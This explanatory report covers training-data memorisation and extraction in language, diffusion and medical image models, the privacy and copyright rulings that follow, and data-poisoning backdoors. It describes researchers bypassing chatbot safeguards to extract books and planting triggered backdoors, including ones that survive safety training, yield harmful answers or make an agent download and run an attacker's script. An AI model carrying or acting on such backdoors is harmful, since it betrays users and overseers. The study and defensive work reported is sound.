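An exact match is easier to define for text than for images. The standard test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. With greedy decoding, the result is yes or no. But most people use language models with random sampling, so it is more useful to measure how often the model would produce the passage.

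Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, computed that probability directly. For a passage $z$ with 50 tokens of prompt, it is the product of the probabilities of each later token:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

One pass through the model gives all fifty factors, so their product can be calculated without generating any text. If the model gave every token a probability of 90%, the whole passage would appear about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

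They applied this test to 14 models whose weights anyone can download and to 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They chose half the books at random and picked the rest to include both popular and obscure titles. In each book they tested overlapping passages starting every ten characters, about 27,000 for *The Great Gatsby*, and recorded how much of the text fell within at least one extractable passage.

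Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The researchers plotted the distribution for two models, Meta's Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each had memorised less than 2% of most books but more than 10% of many others. The table shows the percentage of each of two contrasting novels that could be recovered in passages of at least the given probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
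|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% for passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average over the collection would not have revealed this, much as Imagen's average loss did not reveal its memorised photographs.

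A high probability might only mean that the passage was predictable, so the researchers ran two controls. They tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and it gave high probabilities only to widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. They also tested the Llama models on four books published after training had ended. In one of these books, none of the roughly 62,000 passages reached a probability of even $10^{-13}$%, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold of 0.1% is therefore far above the probability a model gives to text it has not seen, and the study probably undercounts memorised passages. Longer prompts, of up to 800 tokens, made more of the memorised books extractable, but not every passage.

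In these measurements, the tester recovers a book in pieces and has to supply real text from it for each piece. Cooper and colleagues instead gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Their decoding method follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best, so it gives the same result on every run.

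### Books from commercial systems

Companies train their commercial systems to answer as assistants and refuse some requests, and they often filter the outputs too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The only text they supplied from each book was a short opening.

The extraction test finds runs of words in the output that match the book, joins runs separated only by tiny differences, and discards every joined stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of remaining words as a share of the whole book. Coincidence cannot produce matches this long, so the test works even without knowing what the companies trained on. It misses passages that the system reproduced out of order.

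The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. A direct request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of another copyrighted novel and two public-domain books.

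These were the most successful cases. The researchers tried eleven in-copyright books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, and most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. Each figure comes from a system's best single run, and the settings differed between systems, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four by their scores. GPT-4.1's low figure may reflect its refusals rather than what its weights contain. The results don't cover the models that have since replaced these four.

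Extraction figures depend heavily on how long a match has to be. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. It includes any run of five matching words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools 100 attempts at every excerpt, and each prompt contained a detailed summary of the passage that could have supplied some of the words.

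The original paper did not test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how often five-word matches arise without memorisation. Its other controls suggest that such matches are common. When its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, the model still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest verbatim run was 18 words. Cooper helped write both of the book studies above and so has a stake in their standards, but anyone can check the figures behind the objection. The objection does not affect the paper's longer matches, the longest of which ran to about 460 words.

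### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens in any order, so the standard test of giving it 50 tokens and reading off the next 50 is only one of many possible. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, generalised the probability above to any pattern of hidden tokens. If the model fills them in over $N$ steps, and $\Delta_k$ is the set it fills at step $k$, the chance of recovering all of them exactly is

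$$p_z=\prod_{k=1}^{N}\prod_{i\in\Delta_k}p(z_i\mid\text{tokens visible before step }k).$$

When the model fills several tokens in the same step, it predicts each one without seeing the others. Suppose two tokens of an email address are missing. The model gives each correct token a probability of 50% on its own, but gives the second 90% once the first is filled in. Filling both at once succeeds 25% of the time, and filling them one after the other succeeds 45% of the time. The researchers proved that, for a fixed order, splitting the work into finer steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that extra correct context never hurts. The finest split is one token per step, which is how an autoregressive model works, going from left to right.

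The probability varies with the order in which the model fills the gaps, so they averaged it over many orders. They then counted a text as memorised if 10,000 attempts would have at least a 50% chance of recovering it, which requires

$$1-(1-p_z)^{10{,}000}\ge 0.5,$$

or a $p_z$ of about 0.007%.

To compare the two families fairly, Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same text with the same tokens and amount of computation. They fine-tuned both models, along with the larger open diffusion model LLaDA-8B, on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company. They then gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The table shows how many of the 3,000 texts of each kind counted as memorised.

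| Model | Steps | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One per token | 16 | 0 |
| Autoregressive, 1.1B | One per token | 213 | 5 |
| LLaDA-8B | One | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B | One per token | 179 | 23 |

The autoregressive model leaked 13 times as many addresses as a diffusion model of the same size. LLaDA-8B leaked nearly as many as the autoregressive model, but it had about seven times as many parameters and about 150 times as much training text. The researchers suggest that hiding random tokens during training disrupts the long unbroken stretches of text that an autoregressive model learns.

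A test that supplies only the preceding text suits a model that writes from left to right. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares two autoregressive models, an ordinary one and one trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides. They performed almost identically on eight general tasks, but this kind of test extracted different amounts of training data from them. For passages repeated only a few times in training, the extraction rate stayed low for the gap-filling model.

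In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) let the attacker show the model any part of a text. They fine-tuned two open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for five passes through 10,000 documents, then showed each model 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and asked for the rest. After full fine-tuning, 0.18% of passages were extractable from LLaDA when the visible tokens were the first 50, and 0.41% when they were the first 25 and the last 25. For Dream, the rate rose from 0.04% to 0.14%. These rates are all low, but showing both ends of the passage more than doubled the rate for LLaDA and more than tripled it for Dream.

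When tokens were revealed at random, LLaDA guessed 56% of the hidden tokens correctly but completed only 0.37% of passages. A word with visible neighbours on both sides is often easy to guess, so a high count of correct tokens, like five-word matches in books, is not necessarily evidence of memorisation.

The largest effect came when the attacker already had the rest of the document. Suppose the bakery releases the complaint about the collapsed wedding cake with the phone number blacked out, as a court might order, and also offers a model trained on the original. Someone can give the model the redacted email and ask it to fill in the number. Wang and Asokan ran this test on the Enron emails and compared it with two attacks on Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size that they fine-tuned in the same way. The table gives the percentage of email addresses recovered exactly.

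| Information used | Llama 2 7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address | 35.9 | 16.3 | 2.9 |
| Text before it, with the text after it used to choose among 16 guesses | 49.9 | 23.4 | 4.7 |
| All surrounding text, filling the gap directly | – | 40.5 | 10.8 |

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA recovered only 1.4% of the addresses in the last test, so fine-tuning on the emails accounts for nearly all those it recovered afterwards. The first row is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that diffusion models leak less when the attacker has only the preceding text. The last row shows that testing with only the preceding text understates the risk. The autoregressive model still leaked most when the attacker used everything available, so the difference between the families shrank but did not reverse. The gap-filling test also gives the attacker an advantage by revealing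 exactly how many tokens are missing.

Both studies found that more denoising steps expose more training data. Wang and Asokan also found that the model leaked less when it had to generate text in small blocks from left to right than when it could fill gaps anywhere. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the order and varies only the number of steps. A model that can fill gaps in any order starts with the tokens it predicts most confidently, and those help it predict the rest.

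Diffusion language models can also leak training data in a way that autoregressive models cannot directly. Wang and Asokan trained LLaDA and Dream on question-answer pairs, then gave the models the answers and asked for the questions. LLaDA reproduced 3.4% of the questions word for word, and Dream reproduced 1.8%. Someone with a published answer could therefore recover a user's private question if the model had trained on both.

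All these figures on personal details come from data that the researchers added by fine-tuning, because the developers of LLaDA and Dream have not released their original training text. Fine-tuning gives each document extra weight, so the rates probably overstate what the same attacks would recover from the original text.

### Which figures can be compared

Two comparisons between model families hold up well because, in each, the same researchers tested both families under the same conditions. The diffusion models and GANs in Nasr and colleagues' table were trained on the same images and tested in the same way, so the twofold difference between them is a fair comparison, at least for small images and the methods of 2023. Luo and colleagues' two 1.1-billion-parameter models are matched even more closely, but the comparison applies only to an attacker who has the preceding text and nothing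 else.

The other figures start from different information and count different things.

| Model | What the attacker starts with | What counts as recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the most-duplicated images | Whole image, nearly exact | 109 from 350,000 captions |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The weights | SSCD score above 0.6 | 0.13% of outputs |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 tokens at a time | The next 50 tokens, exactly | Under 2% of most books, nearly all of some |
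| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The opening of the book | Stretches of 100 words or more | 95.8% of one novel |
| LLaDA-8B, fine-tuned | The full text around a gap | One email address, exactly | 40.5% of addresses |

Researchers could extract 0.6% of random passages from Llama 3.1 70B, while 0.03% of the captions tested on Stable Diffusion recovered a training image. This twentyfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much more language models leak. The Llama passages were drawn at random, but the captions were chosen because their images were the likeliest to leak, so a random choice of captions would have made the gap wider. On the other hand, a passage of 50 tokens is about 37 words, while a recovered photograph is complete.

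The number of attempts matters as much. As Chen and colleagues point out, if the model produces training image $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time, then $N$ attempts recover on average

$$\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

different images. An image that appears once in a million attempts has a 1% chance of turning up among 10,000 outputs, and a 63% chance among a million. A count of recovered images therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it.

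The criteria for successful extraction allow for very different numbers of attempts. The Stable Diffusion test required ten matching images out of 500, so it could reliably detect only images that appeared well over 2% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted passages with a probability of 0.1%, and Luo and colleagues counted those with a probability of about 0.007%, nearly 300 times lower than the 2% threshold for images. An attacker looking for images that rare with the same 350,000 captions would have to generate 3.5 billion pictures and find a new way to recognise a copy that appeared only once.

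## What privacy and copyright consequences follow when a model holds its training data?

Hospitals can't freely share patients' scans, so research groups have trained generative models on real scans and released synthetic ones, and in some cases the trained models, on the reasoning that a synthetic scan belongs to no patient. This reasoning fails if the synthetic scans are copies of real ones. Copying is more likely when the training dataset is small, as medical datasets often are.

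### Copies of patient scans

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, tested for memorisation on four datasets. They trained latent diffusion models, without captions or labels, on small blocks of heart CT scans around deposits in the arteries, on knee and brain MRI scans, and on X-rays. They used two software packages, MedDiff and MONAI, for the three-dimensional scans and only MONAI for the X-rays. Each model generated as many images as it had trained on.

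A pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss a copy that the model had flipped or slightly rotated. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to turn each scan into a short list of numbers, so that a scan and its flipped or rotated versions get similar lists and different scans get different ones. They measured similarity as the correlation between two lists. To set a cut-off, they paired each training scan with the most similar real scan held out of training, and chose the similarity that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. They counted a training scan as memorised if its similarity to the closest synthetic scan was above this cut-off. The ranges in the table cover the two packages.

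| Training data | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT blocks | 242 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. The second figure is higher because a model can generate the same patient's scan several times.

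Chance resemblances explain little of this. The test flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays when the researchers ran it on real scans that the models had not trained on. Two experts also examined 100 flagged copies from the heart, brain and X-ray data. One rejected 10 and the other 8. Of the rest, one expert judged 22 to be exact apart from rotation, flipping or contrast, while the other judged 47 to be. The remaining copies differed from the originals in fine structure, such as a missing small vessel.

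A copied scan can still identify the patient even if a vessel is missing from the copy. Dar and colleagues cite Packhäuser and colleagues, who could tell that two X-rays taken at different times came from the same person, even when the person's condition had changed. Someone who holds an old X-ray of a patient could use such a method to find a copy of a later one in a supposedly synthetic collection.

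The high rates fit the earlier findings on training time. These models trained for about 20 (the X-rays) to 620 (the heart blocks) steps per image, and other networks began to copy at 16 to 300. Adding patients lowered the risk to each one but did not reduce the number exposed. With the same number of passes through the data, models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 X-rays memorised about 2,700, 3,300 and 3,500 of them, respectively.

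Dar and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that latent diffusion models are more prone to memorisation than the alternatives. A GAN trained on the X-rays produced no real copies, and radiologists rated its images close to those of the diffusion model. But on all three kinds of three-dimensional scan, an autoregressive model memorised a larger share of the training data than either diffusion package did.

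### Are the weights personal data?

A hospital that published these synthetic scans would be publishing patients' scans, whatever the model's legal status. Whether the weights themselves contain patients' data is harder to settle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it does not cover anonymous information. If the weights are personal data, a company needs a legal basis even to keep or run the model, and the people in the training set have rights over it.

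The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), it advised that authorities cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. They should accept a claim of anonymity only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model and that a query would produce it, intentionally or not.

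The assessment has to cover all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The authorities weigh the cost and time, the available technology and any extra information an attacker might have. They may therefore reach different conclusions about a model anyone can download and one only employees can use. Models whose purpose is to reproduce personal data fail without any such assessment. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice.

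Under this test, the legal answer depends largely on experiments like those in the previous section. Because the test applies to every individual, a low average rate of memorisation is not enough. The EDPB also warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks, which matches the finding that diffusion language models leak more when the attacker can give them both the beginning and the end of a passage. Some of the other evidence the EDPB suggests is weaker. Training methods that reduce overfitting do not necessarily prevent memorisation, and the ratio of training data to parameters predicts copying poorly on its own. The EDPB says that no item on its list is conclusive.

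Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had taken the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The Commissioner argued that language models store no personal data, because they split a name such as "Mia Müller" into tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü", "ller"), none of which refers to anyone, and their weights record only how such fragments tend to follow one another. The EU's highest court had earlier treated items such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those identifiers serve to point to a particular person or thing.

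This argument is weak because it would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of codes for single letters. The important question is whether the whole sequence can be recovered. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

The Commissioner's second argument relies on EU case law, under which information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Attacks on language models require expertise and may be illegal in Germany, and the Commissioner says that confirming an output is a copy requires the original training data. That last claim is too strong. Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recognised copied images by checking whether a model's outputs agreed with one another, and two commercial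 chatbots produced most of a novel when asked directly.

Those experiments, however, recovered famous or heavily repeated works. A private person's phone number may appear once in trillions of words, and the high recovery rates for personal details come from models that researchers had fine-tuned on those details. The argument from effort may therefore hold for many people whose details are in a very large training set, but it is much weaker for fine-tuned models, which the Commissioner acknowledges can reproduce training data. Neither argument transfers easily to image models, which the Hamburg paper does not cover. Dar and colleagues' models produced recognisable knee scans from their training data without any attack.

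The two positions lead to different answers when someone asks for erasure. Suppose the customer who complained about her wedding cake asks the bakery to erase her data. On the Hamburg view, she can demand that the chatbot's answers stop revealing her phone number, but the bakery does not have to change the weights. Under the EDPB's test, the bakery must first establish whether anyone could plausibly extract the number from the model. If someone could, the weights contain her personal data, so her request covers them too.

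Technical evidence could settle that question. Given Wang and Asokan's results on redacted emails, a bakery that had released a redacted copy of the complaint would find it hard to call its risk insignificant. The risk would be lower if nobody outside the bakery had seen any part of the email. If the weights contained the number, the bakery would have to retrain the model without the email or find another way to remove the number.

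The positions also differ on unlawfully trained models. The Hamburg Commissioner holds that the developer's violation does not affect a company that merely uses the finished model. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, the company should check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully to build it.

The EDPB's position carries more weight than the Hamburg Commissioner's, because national authorities are supposed to take "utmost account" of it, while the Hamburg Commissioner published a discussion paper intended to stimulate debate. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, has since held a consultation on personal data in AI models, with the EDPB's opinion as background (*Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, 2025).

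### The rulings in Munich and London

Copyright law raises a similar question about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. If the weights contain a copy of a song, a company that publishes them distributes the song to everyone who downloads the model, even if no user ever asks for the lyrics. Two courts reached opposite conclusions on this question in November 2025.

In Munich, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It held that such memorisation is a reproduction under copyright law. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs, and the European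 Audiovisual Observatory notes that each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

The order raises the same practical problem as a request for erasure. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that OpenAI could not easily remove training data from a finished model, but still required it to prevent further infringement. A filter can keep lyrics out of the answers without changing the weights. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

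The same regional court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard evidence from academic research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. The court found that Suno had infringed six compositions in several ways, including by memorising them in the model.

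In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images claimed that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures. It dropped this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers bringing an "infringing copy" into the country. Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its rights (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

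Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights could be an infringing copy even if they contained no actual copy of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce any copyright works, and never has, is not an infringing copy. That is too broad as a general description of Stable Diffusion, since Carlini and colleagues recovered 109 training images from version 1.4, but Getty's argument did not depend on memorisation.

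The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point in December 2025, saying it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against a separate finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty's appeal went before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

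The courts describe models in incompatible ways, but the facts before them also differed. GEMA named nine lyrics and showed that ChatGPT reproduced substantial parts of them. Getty asked the court to treat an entire model as an infringing copy because of how Stability AI had made it. Even under the Munich court's reasoning, Getty could still have lost unless it identified photographs that the model had memorised.

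### When is a memorised work a copy?

US courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A disk that holds a model's weights is a material object. Early claimants argued that a model infringes every work it was trained on, but courts generally rejected this. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue more narrowly that a novel is fixed in the weights if someone can recover a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from them, even though nobody can read the novel by looking at the numbers.

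On this view, the copying happens during training, and later regurgitation only reveals it. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore reject the comparison with a video recorder, which contains no films until its owner records one. They also deny that users who work hard to extract a text are responsible for its presence in the model. Refusals and output filters may stop a chatbot from reproducing a memorised novel, but the copy remains in the weights.

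Lemley and Cooper agree that models can encode works, but they find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful in deciding whether a model that may or may not produce a work when used is a copy of it. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and find a copy of a particular work only if extracting it is straightforward. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Stability AI, in several of these cases. He and Cooper disclose this and state that the work is their own.

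The two approaches differ in practice on works that a model has memorised but that are hard to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider these copies if someone can recover them by some means. Under the functional approach they probably are not copies, but a new attack that made extraction easy could change their status without any change to the weights.

Experiments can measure how easily someone can extract a work, but a judge would have to decide how easy extraction must be to matter legally. The share of the first *Harry Potter* novel that researchers could recover from Llama 3.1 70B more than halved when they required each passage to have at least a 50% chance of appearing instead of 1%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one such threshold over another.

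A court would also have to decide whether to test the weights or the service built on them. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of the same novel, perhaps because of its refusals. If a court tested only the service, OpenAI could avoid liability for a copy in the model by improving its safeguards. A company that publishes its weights could not do this, since anyone can run them without the safeguards.

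Technical evidence is most decisive on whether an output is a copy. The control tests on books published after training show that long exact matches do not arise by chance, contrary to the Hamburg Commissioner's objection that a model may match its training data by coincidence. Membership inference is less useful in copyright, because proof that a photograph was in the training set shows that the developer copied it during training, but not that the weights still contain it. It matters more in data protection, because a person's presence in a training set can by itself reveal a diagnosis, and the EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that companies should test for.

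Another part of the dispute concerns the copies that developers make in order to train, which exist whether or not the model memorises anything. Lemley and Cooper cite two US decisions from 2025 that found such copying of books to train language models to be fair use, an exception to copyright, and another that denied the exception to a company whose legal research tool competed with the owner of the training material.

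In the EU, the Court of Justice may resolve some of these questions. The Munich court pointed to a Hungarian case pending there but ruled without waiting for it. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini reproduces news articles. That suggestion concerns the model's outputs, not its weights.

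The first US class action against image-generation companies, brought by artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and others, is moving slowly. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the court will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether to decide the case without a trial.

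## How few poisoned examples does it take to change a generative model?

Poisoning experiments suggest that the number of planted examples needed depends largely on how much of the clean data contradicts them. Language models of very different sizes learned a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents when its trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data. Making an image model add a logo without any trigger required poisoning at least a quarter of the training images. An attacker who can edit the finished weights needs no poisoned examples.

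### How poison gets in and what it aims at

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page or edit Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. This attacker can only add or change text, and the developer still decides how to filter it and train on it.

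People who fine-tune models often download datasets that strangers uploaded to sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. An attacker could also infiltrate the contractors who supply companies with fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this route less.

An attacker can also publish a finished model, in which case they control the data, the training method and the weights. Hugging Face hosts more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet, an add-on that lets users steer an image generator with an outline or a depth map. According to *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025), anyone can upload another with little or no checking.

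An attacker may want to damage the whole model, corrupt one concept or plant a backdoor. The bakery's competitor could send thousands of garbled emails to make all the model's replies worse. He could send emails that use "gluten-free" to mean "sugar-free", so that only the answers about gluten go wrong. Or he could plant the backdoor that sends customers who mention lavender sponge to his shop.

Ordinary testing is likely to reveal general damage, and anyone who asks about gluten may notice the corrupted concept, but the backdoor shows only when its trigger appears. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoored language model's accuracy differed from the original's by at most one percentage point on eight standard benchmarks. Guessing the trigger approximately doesn't help much either, since their fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled it.

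### The same 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Large models would then be fairly safe, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the dataset's size.

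They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, giving 72 models.

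The backdoor was deliberately simple: the model should write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers gave the finished models the openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text of $n$ tokens is:

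$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, a small share of the training data (see table).

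| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also took hold at similar stages of training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. The number of poisoned documents a model had been trained on so far predicted whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean text in between hardly mattered.

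### Why the count could matter more than the rate

This result is compatible with the evidence on copying, where an image's share of the training set strongly affected how soon a model copied it, once the length of training is taken into account. The number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and so does the number of steps in one pass through it. Each of these language models was trained for roughly one pass through its text, so a poisoned document had about the same effect in a long run as in a short one.

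The backdoor can survive training on the clean text between poisoned documents because that text does not contain the trigger, and so does not train the model to respond to it differently. For the same reason, a language model can store an email without harming its answers to other enquiries. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text they train on.

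The researchers checked the finding with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training from published intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

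The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so crowding the examples into a few steps wastes some of them. In one test, they trained the model on fully poisoned batches, starting from three points in its original training. Four batches produced a strong backdoor each time, whether the model had already seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The constant count therefore holds for a given behaviour and a given way of delivering the poison, and 250 documents may not be enough in other cases.

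The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on examples in which the assistant refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They mixed these with clean examples, and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined how often the trigger produced a harmful answer. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

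### What further training removes

Developers usually keep training a model after the poisoned data runs out. Souly and colleagues took backdoored models that switched to German almost every time and continued training them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such cases, the researchers drew no general rule.

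In another run, with five poisoned batches near the end of training, the backdoor's success then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 clean steps to 100 would reduce it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set it off just after poisoning, but soon stopped doing so.

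Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on good answers and often reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results). When Souly and colleagues tested this stage, the backdoors they had planted in pretraining did not survive. But Zhang and colleagues had found in 2024 that backdoors that produced gibberish survived, while those that produced harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues also found in 2024 that backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models, but they had planted them by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

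The main limit of the 250-document result is that it concerns only a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. This behaviour is easy to teach, since the output only has to be incoherent, and easy to measure as soon as pretraining ends. Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex backdoor would need more documents, and whether one could survive realistic post-training.

### A backdoor that runs commands

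In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents, which are language models connected to a program that executes the commands they write. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one successful backdoor gives lasting access to the user's machine.

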